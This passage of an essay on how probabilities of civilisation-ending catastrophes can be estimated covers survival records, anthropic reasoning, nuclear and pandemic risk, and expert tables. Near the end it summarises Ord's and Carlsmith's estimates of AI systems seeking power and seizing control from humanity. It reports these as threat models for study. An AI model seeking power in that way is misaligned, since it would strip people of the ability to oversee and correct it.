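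The formulas also leave out harm, which is a worse omission. They use the number of kinds and how often each has appeared, but not what any of them does, so they treat a new colour in the urn the same way whether it stands for penicillin or nerve gas. Schipper describes the reasoning as being about objects "stripped of their concepts", labelled only by when they first appeared.

Suppose people will invent five fundamentally new technologies a decade, or 37 between now and 2100. If one such technology in ten thousand would end civilisation, the probability that at least one of them does so is about 0.4%. If one in a hundred would, the probability is about 31%. The whole difference comes from the share of technologies that would end civilisation. Counting past technologies could in principle help estimate how many new ones to expect, but it would not settle that share.

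### "None of the above"

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with theories. A physicist who compares two theories has to allow that both may be wrong. The *catch-all hypothesis* is the claim that the truth is something not on the list. A risk analyst can add the same item to a list that includes nuclear war and engineered disease, which makes the list complete and allows its probabilities to add up to one.

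The problem arises when new evidence comes in, because a Bayesian can't revise a credence in a hypothesis without its *likelihood*, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the physicist gives 50% to theory A, 40% to theory B and 10% to the catch-all. An experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 2% under A and 1% under B. The physicist has to choose a likelihood for the catch-all without a written theory to calculate it from. A choice of 0.1% lowers the catch-all from 10% to below 1%, while a choice of 50% raises it to about 78%. In either case, theory A ends up two and a half times as probable as B.

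For this reason the philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. Several philosophers have concluded that scientists should compare the theories they have and leave the catch-all without a definite probability. That is often good enough in a laboratory, but it does not give the total risk to civilisation. An analyst who knows only that nuclear war is twice as likely as disease to end civilisation does not know whether the total risk is 3% or 30%.

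De Canson thinks this pessimism is overdone, because a person may know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can sensibly conclude that it is probably neither. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many admired theories later proved wrong can think it very probable that today's theories will also prove wrong.

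She is right. In her examples, the reader relies on knowing the giver's taste, and the physicist relies on knowing the history of physics. Similarly, a risk analyst knows that no list of threats from 1900 included nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to think that today's lists are missing something that will seem important in 2090. But the analyst has no comparable knowledge for judging whether the missing item will end civilisation.

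In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson instead doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of *all* the other ways the world might be. They therefore replace the catch-all with a narrower version, which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every situation she can describe, yet decide against the plan because of situations she can't describe. Steele and Stefánsson consider this rational, and think that something about how bad she expects the undescribed outcomes to be can be inferred from her decision.

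### When the list grows

Sooner or later, somebody describes a possibility that was missing from the list. Steele and Stefánsson call this *awareness growth*. It differs from ordinary learning, in which evidence shifts belief among possibilities already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, when a new possibility is added, the probabilities of the old rival possibilities fall to make room for it, but the ratios between them stay the same.

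Say a forecaster thinks that if civilisation falls, there is a 60% chance the cause will be nuclear war and a 40% chance it will be natural disease. She then learns of engineered viruses and gives them 25%. Under the rule, nuclear war drops to 45% and natural disease to 30%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The same rule holds for De Morgan's urn, where drawing the black ball adds a new colour without changing the ratio of red balls to green ones.

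Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule can't hold in general. One counterexample is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had not considered the theory, and once Einstein proposed it, it changed how probable they found rival claims about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light. In a better counterexample, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning his birthday party. He had not thought of that, and it makes an affair less probable relative to a possibility he had already considered, that the two are just good friends.

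In 1983, for example, a group of scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Anyone who had not thought of this before had reason to raise the probability of extinction through nuclear war relative to extinction through disease. In all these cases, the content of the new idea gives a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. A new colour drawn from an urn has no such content, so it leaves the relative probabilities of the known colours unchanged.

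So a forecaster can expect her list to grow without being able to work out how that will change the probabilities already on it. Steele and Stefánsson think she can still adjust her forecasts, because people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something, such as the first use of a powerful new technology. This gives her a reason to make the catch-all larger in some forecasts than in others, though not a way to calculate its size.

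### The forced bet

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti both proposed reading people's degrees of belief from the bets they would accept. This gives a quick way to get a probability from someone who denies having one. An interviewer could offer a sceptic a choice of two free tickets. One pays $100 if a commercial fusion power station is running by 2040, and the other pays $100 if none is. Most people will prefer one ticket. The interviewer then changes the prizes until the sceptic no longer cares which ticket to take. If that happens when the first ticket pays $900 and the second $100, the sceptic is acting as if the probability of fusion by 2040 were 10%, since 10% of $900 equals 90% of $100.

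The chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe before 2100 depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Almost everyone has some view of how likely such inventions are, though a sceptic may insist that they are unforeseeable. They would prefer a ticket that pays a million dollars if fusion is developed to one that pays a dollar if it isn't, and a person with no view at all would have no reason for that preference.

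Someone betting that civilisation will end has to receive the money first, because nobody could collect afterwards. If she takes $90 now and promises to repay $100 in 2100 provided civilisation still stands, the bet is fair at a 10% probability of collapse, ignoring interest. Practical choices have the same structure. A government that declines to pay for protection against unknown diseases has taken one side of a bet, regardless of its ministers' views on the philosophy of probability.

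The betting argument shows that people who must act can't avoid behaving as if they had credences about such things. But Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that it requires the bettor always to be ready to take one side or the other, and he wonders whether any financier has ever felt bound to do so. People who are free to decline often turn down both sides, which is one reason some theorists prefer a range of probabilities to a single figure.

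More importantly, as with the tickets on AGI, the bets test only consistency. Binmore imagines a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky at roulette and bets with perfect consistency. Her bets imply exact probabilities for where the ball will land, but those probabilities are wrong. Anyone at the roulette table can discover this by watching how often each number comes up. If Alice were betting on inventions of the 2080s, nobody could show her the error in time.

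When people are forced to give a probability, their answer may even depend on the wording of the question. People with no relevant knowledge may well say 50% if asked whether the next wholly new danger will be biological or not. If asked whether it will be biological, chemical, physical or something else, the same people may give biological only 25%. Both answers are credences and could be used for a bet, but they differ only because the question was worded differently.

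Critics of forecasting often cite Andrew Wiles, who was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning of 19 September 1994 when he saw how to repair it. He knew more than anyone about how near the solution was, yet he would probably have bet against succeeding that morning. The story shows that an expert's sense of distance from a discovery can be badly misleading, but not that such credences are worthless, since something with a probability of one in a hundred should happen occasionally. To judge them, one would also need to look at cases in which other mathematicians felt the same despair and were right.

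### Small worlds and large ones

Deutsch said he had no quarrel with Bayesian decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its modern form, thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply it everywhere. He restricted it to what he called *small worlds*. Binmore (2007) recounts in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* that Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where you can always look before you leap, from large worlds, where there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

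The restriction follows from Savage's view of how people arrive at sensible probabilities. On Binmore's reading, a person begins with gut feelings. She then asks what she would believe after each piece of information that might reach her, and where these beliefs clash, she adjusts her feelings until they are consistent. Savage did this himself when the economist Maurice Allais caught him in an inconsistency in Paris. The resulting probabilities deserve some respect because she has checked them so thoroughly. But she can't check how she would react to information she can't imagine. Binmore remarks that no one would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light might not simply add together.

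In a large world, then, it can be reasonable to change one's mind in ways that Bayes's rule does not allow. For example, a person may think one event more likely than another, then reverse that ranking after coming across something she had never considered. Steele and Stefánsson reach much the same conclusion from their birthday party example.

Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which is why the chess spectator's task was so easy. The naturalist's wood is also a fairly small world, because although she doesn't know which birds live there, she knows that the next event will be seeing another bird. By contrast, the next seventy-odd years of human history are about as large a world as anyone could pick.

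Binmore's argument leaves room for probabilities in large worlds. He rejects the belief that Bayesian theory is the *only* rational way to decide in every situation, but he is content to keep it as a tool. He doesn't object, for instance, when statisticians defend their starting probabilities by pointing out that similar ones have worked well in similar cases. That standard is sensible, and a forecaster can meet it without describing what will happen. The Good–Turing estimate can meet it, because a naturalist can try the estimate in many woods and see how often the next bird is new. We can't test a credence about a civilisation-ending invention in the same way, because we lack comparable centuries to try it on.

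The critics are therefore wrong that a probability needs a description of the idea it concerns. But other people have no reason to adopt it without some evidence about similar things. The naturalist who gives 20% to an unknown bird bases her figure on ten observations and a method that someone else can repeat. A person who says 20% when made to bet on an unknown invention destroying civilisation has also stated a genuine probability, but may have chosen the number only because they had to give an answer.

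## What can humanity's record of survival tell us?

Forecasters have less than a century of experience with nuclear weapons, which did not exist before 1945, and even less with engineered viruses. For asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers, they have about 2,000 comparable centuries, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. This record also covers natural dangers that nobody has identified, since those would have killed our ancestors too. It therefore limits how likely the natural dangers in the catch-all can be, without anyone having to describe them.

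Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how tight the limit is. They assumed that natural causes have had the same small probability of wiping out humanity every year, called the hazard rate, μ. If μ is 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving one year is 0.9999, and the probability of surviving T years is 0.9999^T, which is very nearly e^(−μT), where e is about 2.718. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been e^(−20), or about one in 500 million.

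To get an upper limit on μ, we choose the lowest probability of surviving this long that we will accept, then solve for μ. If we accept a probability as low as one in a million, 200,000 × μ can be at most 13.8, and μ at most about 1 in 14,000 a year. If we accept nothing below one in ten, 200,000 × μ can be at most 2.3, and the limit falls to 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also applied the one-in-ten threshold to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, and got a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

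| Record of survival | Luck we refuse to believe in | Limit per year | Limit for the 73 years from 2027 to 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in a million | 1 in 14,000 | about 0.5% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | one in ten | 1 in 87,000 | about 0.08% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | one in ten | 1 in 870,000 | about 0.008% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far below them. They also depend a little on a person's prior beliefs, since someone already convinced that the rate is high would need more evidence than this to give up that belief. Someone who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible ends up with a 10% credence that the rate is above 1 in 87,000, and should give natural extinction before 2100 a probability of 73/200,073, or about 0.04%.

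The figure for the genus is less reliable than the other two. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and ours is the only species of *Homo* left, since the others, including the Neanderthals, have died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals. The highest rate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which is well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 (11.5 per million) but above the limit of 1 in 870,000 (1.15 per million).

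### Where physics supplies the number

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without relying on the survival record, because they can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million asteroids over 150 years, each at least 140 metres across and large enough to devastate a region. Three hit the Earth in those 750 million asteroid-years, a rate of four per billion. About 22,800 asteroids of this size probably exist, so the Earth would be hit about once every 11,000 years on average. At that rate, the probability of at least one impact between 2027 and 2099 is about 0.7%.

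Three hits is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the estimated rate by a third. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroid population that corrects for what telescopes miss, gives about half the rate, with one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years. The astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate falls inside that range, although astronomers have since discovered thousands more asteroids. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered asteroids are probably "known unknowns", with orbits much like those of the asteroids already found. They make an exception for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers then knew only two. Deutsch similarly accepted probabilities for the asteroid belt but not for the rest of the galaxy.

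An asteroid that threatened the whole species would have to be much larger. According to *NEOMOD 3*, one more than a kilometre across hits the Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average, a chance of roughly 1 in 8,000 or 9,000 for the rest of the century. For asteroids over five kilometres, it cites 16 to 32 impacts per billion years, which makes the chance of one by 2100 at most about 1 in 430,000. These averages overstate the present danger, because astronomers have already found more than 90% of the large asteroids (Baum, 2022, *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*), and none of those is on course to hit us.

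Volcanologists estimate eruption rates from old deposits of ash and rock, and their estimates agree less well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often eruptions exceed 1,000 cubic kilometres, once every 1.1 million years and, from later work, once every 17,000 years. These rates imply a chance of about 0.007% or 0.4% over 73 years. People survived all four eruptions of roughly that size that Baum lists for the past 100,000 years, so even the higher figure is a poor guide to the risk of extinction. The lava floods that geologists associate with mass extinctions happen once every 20 to 30 million years.

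### Does survival hide the danger?

People can only observe a past that humanity survived. If an eruption had killed everyone 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this *observer selection effect* makes the past look safer than it was.

In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% probability of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Picture 2,000 planets like ours. The eruption happens on 1,000 of them and leaves survivors on 100, while the other 1,000 planets have no eruption. So 1,100 planets still have people on them, and only 100 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The survivors would estimate the probability at 9%, when it was really 5.5 times as high. The gap grows with the deadliness of the event. For events that would certainly kill everyone,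 Ćirković and colleagues thought we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". (The asteroid figures above largely escape this problem, because they come from telescopes.)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect could have distorted their limits. They assumed that a species needs some time before it can study its own past, and modelled that delay in four ways. In the simplest model, the ability appears by chance, with the same probability every year. However small that probability is, the limits change little, from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the ability to appear. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast. Those scientists would find that their species had a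 short past, whereas ours has a long one.

The bias becomes serious only if scientists can't appear early in a species' history. If they always take exactly 200,000 years to appear, every species that produces them will already have survived at least that long, however dangerous its planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a rigid timetable was implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

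Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the limits never needed correcting. Suppose that Jack, on Earth, and Jill, on Mars, both study the Earth's eruptions. Only Jill could have found the Earth lifeless, because she would have been born whatever happened there. In fact she finds it alive, with the same past eruptions that Jack finds. They now have the same evidence about how often eruptions happen, so if Jill can use the record without correcting it, Jack can too.

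The 5.5-fold correction is wrong because it ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose the record covers eleven periods of a million years and contains one eruption, which people had a 10% chance of surviving, as before. Suppose also that the probability of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among planets with survivors, a record with just one eruption is about four times as common if the probability is 1 in 2, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable if the probability is 1 in 11. Together, these results favour 1 in 11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1.

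Thomas acknowledges that the argument takes a side in a wider dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an essay on GreaterWrong, finds that the two main theories in that dispute agree here. Under one, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who ever live. The other adds the assumption that universes with more observers are more probable to begin with. In the essay's example, the Cold War was equally likely to have been very dangerous, with a 99% chance of killing everyone, or less dangerous, with a 10% chance. Survival was 90 times as probable in the second case, so under both theories survivors should favour it by 90 to 1. Surviving the Cold War is therefore evidence about how dangerous it was, although some people say it is no evidence of anything. For natural extinction, the disagreement about the shadow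 makes little practical difference, because even Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction is small unless scientists can appear only late.

### Predicting the end from our place in history

The physicist J. Richard Gott tried to forecast from much less. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that we are random observers. If nothing is special about the moment we observe something, there is a 95% probability that we are observing it during the middle 95% of its existence. At the start of that period, its future is 39 times as long as its past, and at the end it is one thirty-ninth as long. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, so the rule gave it between 11 weeks and 312 more years. It fell 20 years later. For a species 200,000 years old, the same rule gives between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

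The main objection is that the rule uses only age. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book on observer selection, Bostrom imagines a member of a gang that will blow up Stonehenge tonight and has already loaded the explosives into a truck. It would be silly for that person to expect the stones to last because they have stood for thousands of years. We also know much more than humanity's age that bears on its prospects, including which weapons it has built. Monton and Roush (2001) add in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott is not justified in assuming that the human race will end at all.

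The *doomsday argument* proper, developed mainly by the philosopher John Leslie, uses births instead of years and does allow for other evidence. In an example from Bostrom, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and you start with a 5% probability that there will only ever be 200 billion people and a 95% probability that there will be 200 trillion. If you are a random member of everyone who will ever be born, your place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%.

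That conclusion depends on the first theory above, which treats you as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Under the second theory, your existence makes the larger total 1,000 times as probable relative to the smaller one, which exactly cancels the shift and returns the estimate to 5%. Both theories have uncomfortable implications, and the second favours a crowded universe before anyone has looked for evidence of one. People also disagree about whom to count as observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) argues that this choice makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough, but the paper is about life elsewhere in the universe.

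Even if the argument works, we can infer very little from it about the risk before 2100. At roughly 130 million births a year, the 140 billion people still to come in Bostrom's smaller total would take more than a thousand years to be born. Beard and colleagues found that writers had used versions of the argument to support estimates ranging from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. They rated it very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, though they accepted that it might help someone choose a prior.

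### A civilisation is easier to lose than a species

The bound on the risk of natural extinction holds despite these disputes, but it covers only the death of everyone. Baum objects that a 200,000-year record provides little evidence about whether modern civilisation could withstand the same hazards, because civilisation did not exist for most of that time.

Solar storms are Baum's best example. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and a similar one in the Stone Age would have harmed nobody. Today it could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. Baum cites estimates that such storms happen once every 100, 150 or 500 years, which would put the probability of at least one between 2027 and 2099 at about 52%, 39% or 14%. Published studies suggest that the damage could cost up to trillions of dollars and that recovery could take several years, which is well short of collapse. But Baum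 notes that nobody has studied the effects of the much stronger storms of 775 and 994 as closely.

Other hazards have changed in a similar way. A disease that once killed an isolated band of hunters, and left no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by air travel. Even a small asteroid could start a catastrophe if officers mistook the explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum documented seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. Most people today also depend on distant strangers for food, and might not know how to grow their own if trade stopped.

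Civilisation in some form has existed for about 10,000 years. Under the survival formula and the one-in-ten standard, that record rules out only rates of worldwide collapse above about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 1.7% over 73 years. Industrial civilisation is perhaps 200 years old, and by the same standard its record would allow a probability of collapse before 2100 as high as 57%. That figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and it is high because 200 years is too short a record to exclude much.

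Baum's objection is less damaging to the bound on extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, observes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and over eight billion people are now spread across every continent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who foresaw part of the objection, calculated that modern conditions would have to have made natural diseases at least 14 times as dangerous to the species for such a disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Air travel might conceivably have increased the danger that much, but the claim would need evidence.

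### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

The method barely constrains the risk from new hazards. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only extinction rates above 2.8% a year. A rate of 2.8% would make extinction by 2100 about 87% probable. For a weapon that nobody has invented yet, T is zero and e^(−μT) is 1 for every μ, so our survival so far does not rule out any extinction rate.

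We can instead ask about a less extreme event, the use of a nuclear weapon in war, which has not happened since August 1945. Suppose that the probability of use is the same every year, and that before looking at the record we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible (a *uniform prior*). After 81 years without use, the probability that the next year will also pass without use is 82/83. If it does, the probability for the year after is 83/84, and so on up to 154/155 for the seventy-third year. When we multiply these fractions, most of the terms cancel, and the probability of no use in all 73 years is 82/155, or about 53%. The probability of at least one use by the end of 2099 is therefore about 47%.

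Many statisticians would choose a *Jeffreys prior*, which gives more weight to values close to 0 and 1. The first fraction is then 81.5/82, the next is 82.5/83, and the product of all 73 fractions is about 73%, which leaves a 27% probability of use. For events that have never happened, Baum uses a rule of thumb that puts the annual probability at one divided by three times the number of years. For 81 years that is about 0.4% a year, or 26% over the period. Gott's rule gives 47%, because it is nearly the same here as a uniform prior.

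The gap between 27% and 47% comes entirely from the choice of prior. With 200,000 years of data, the same two priors give natural extinction by 2100 a probability of about 0.02% and 0.04%, and no sensible decision would depend on the difference. The nuclear estimate also depends on the starting year. If we include 1945, when nuclear weapons were used, the uniform prior gives 72% instead of 47%.

The assumption of a constant annual probability is also doubtful. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and hardly anyone would put them that high for 1995. More countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1962, and they have different leaders and warning systems. Counting the years without nuclear use treats them all as equally risky, though the count can still serve as a rough starting point. A forecaster who puts the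 probability of nuclear use by 2100 at 1% should explain why the next 73 years will be so much safer than an 81-year record can establish.

These figures cover any use of nuclear weapons, even one small bomb on a battlefield, so they are not probabilities of extinction or even of collapse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone. If the first use always led to a nuclear war, and there was only one such war, the 47% chance of use would mean about a 0.05% chance of extinction. If one war in ten killed everyone, the chance would be almost 5%. The 81-year record can't help anyone choose between those two figures, because it contains no nuclear war.

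## Can the risks people create be estimated by breaking them into steps?

No war has yet been fought in which both sides used nuclear weapons, but several crises could have led to one, and an analyst can count those. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a crisis as dangerous as the one over Cuba, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did set off such a crisis, so he put the chance of that step at one in three. He then judged that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that a first use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the four figures gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between about 1.5% and 31% over the 73 years from 2027 to 2099.

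The arithmetic is valid for any event, however unusual. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first has happened, and so on. But multiplying the numbers doesn't make them more accurate. Hellman took the rate of dangerous events and the share that became crises from history, but the chances of escalation are his own credences. Those credences account for the whole 25-fold gap between his lowest and highest answers. Beard and colleagues add that he openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

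### Ten ways to get a number

Breaking a risk into a chain of steps, as Hellman did, is one of ten methods that Beard and colleagues found in use or thought promising. They rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness.

| Method | What the analyst does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from our place in history, as in the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
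| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends a record of smaller events, or multiplies a short chain | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Maps the combinations of failures that would cause the disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but lets one failure make another more likely | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reuses a detailed model of the climate, epidemics or asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
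| Individual opinion | Gives a considered personal judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combines many people's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Counts some people's answers more than others' | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, or has them compare reasons and revise | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
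| Prediction markets | Reads the probability from the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method was rated best on everything. Beard and colleagues most wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more often, and they complained that researchers kept quoting poorly made estimates when better ones existed. The ratings are themselves informal opinions, and nobody has been able to score the ten methods by how well they predict the end of civilisation.

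Baum noticed from the table that the methods that give better results are harder to use, and concluded that there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off between rigour and ease in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. They have a point, since it takes an analyst almost no effort to write down the reasoning behind a number and how confident she is in it.

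Baum's other objection, about severity, is more damaging. Most of the studies in the review estimated how likely an event such as a nuclear war is, but not how likely it is to end civilisation. Hellman's figures, for example, cover the likelihood of full-scale nuclear war but not whether the survivors could feed themselves afterwards. Estimating severity requires studying the aftermath of catastrophes, including cases in which two disasters that people could survive separately happen together.

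### One model, two answers

Virologists have argued for years about experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them. Such an experiment could start a pandemic if a laboratory worker caught the virus and the laboratory then failed to contain it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed the experiments, estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of these two events. Ron Fouchier, who carried out the experiments, used the same simple model. According to Beard and colleagues, their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

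With only two steps, a gap that size requires the estimates to differ roughly 3,000-fold at each step. Both sides had records of laboratory accidents but disagreed about which were relevant. Fouchier argued that safety standards had generally risen, so old accidents overstate the present danger. Deciding which past cases to count is the reference class problem, and splitting the risk into steps had only moved it from the pandemic to the laboratory.

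Extrapolating from small events to large ones is just as sensitive to assumptions. Some analysts assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. If that factor is ten, attacks that kill eight billion people are eight million times rarer than attacks that kill at least 1,000, but if it is five, they are only about 67,000 times rarer. A short record of small attacks can easily fit both factors, and it can't guarantee that the pattern holds for attacks that kill everyone.

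Fault trees deal with more complicated routes to disaster. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. The probabilities of these failures roughly add up if any one of them would be enough, and multiply if all of them have to happen. Suppose an accidental missile launch requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in a hundred alerts. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail once in 10,000 alerts. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a power cut that disables both, they fail together about once in 900 alerts. Bayesian networks can represent such connections, although the analyst has to supply a probability for each.

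An honest analysis of this kind can produce a very wide range. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. If the rate stayed constant, the probability of such a war between 2027 and 2099 would be between 0.07% and 99.5%. Rowe and Beard warn that policy-makers tend to take such a range to mean that nobody knows anything and the risk can be ignored. They argue instead that an upper limit of 7% a year is a reason to pay attention. That seems right, provided that the upper limit reflects more than the analyst's reluctance to rule things out.

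### Ord's one in six

The best-known figures covering all the risks come from a table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which lists his probability that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values ("unaligned AI") | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
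| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If the hazards are independent, the entries combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six. More than half of that comes from AI, and almost none comes from the natural hazards, for which the evidence is best.

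Ord explained the AI entry to the careers charity 80,000 Hours as two steps. He gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one in five chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Neither figure is a measurement. The entry for unforeseen risks is a catch-all hypothesis, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. Nobody could derive that number from data, but omitting the entry would have amounted to setting the risk at zero, which would be harder to defend.

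He told readers not to take the table's numbers as completely objective or precise, and said that each could easily be three times higher or lower. The total would be about 6% if every risk were three times lower, and about 47% if every risk were three times higher. Two competent teams can differ by a factor of ten million in their estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents, so even this margin looks narrow for entries that depend on future technology.

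Ord's estimates also allow for people recognising the dangers and responding to them, whereas Beard and colleagues generally assume that efforts stay at their present level. His figures are therefore not directly comparable with estimates made on that assumption. On AI, Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual slide into dependence, but doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

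How much these faults matter depends on what the table is used for. Rowe and Beard distinguish between using a probability to predict, to set priorities, and to give people a provisional figure to coordinate around. Setting priorities requires only a ranking. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, so AI would still rank well above nuclear war even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low. Errors of that size could reverse his ranking of engineered pandemics above "other risks". Both comparisons assume that his margin of error is correct.

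### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made a much more explicit estimate for AI. He considered highly capable systems that make plans and understand their situation, and that might seek power because it would help them achieve almost any goal. He set out six steps to catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

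| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great harm, such as a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
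| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2021 his estimate was about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He must have become more pessimistic about what would happen once people could build such systems and wanted to, because even if the first two steps were certain, his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9%.

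Small changes to the probability of each step change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say whether their credence in a claim like the fifth step is 30%, 40% or 50%. Someone who thinks each of six steps is "more likely than not" could defend a total of 1.6%, by giving each step 50%, or 53%, by giving each 90%.

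Carlsmith's chain is nonetheless far more useful to a critic than a bare 5% would have been, because a critic can say which step is wrong. It also shows where Deutsch's objection applies. The third step, how hard it will be to make AI safe, depends directly on ideas that researchers have not had yet. The second depends more on commercial and military incentives, which are much more familiar, so an economist could have had sensible grounds for the 80% without knowing anything about future engineers' methods.

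### Do long chains make a risk look too small?

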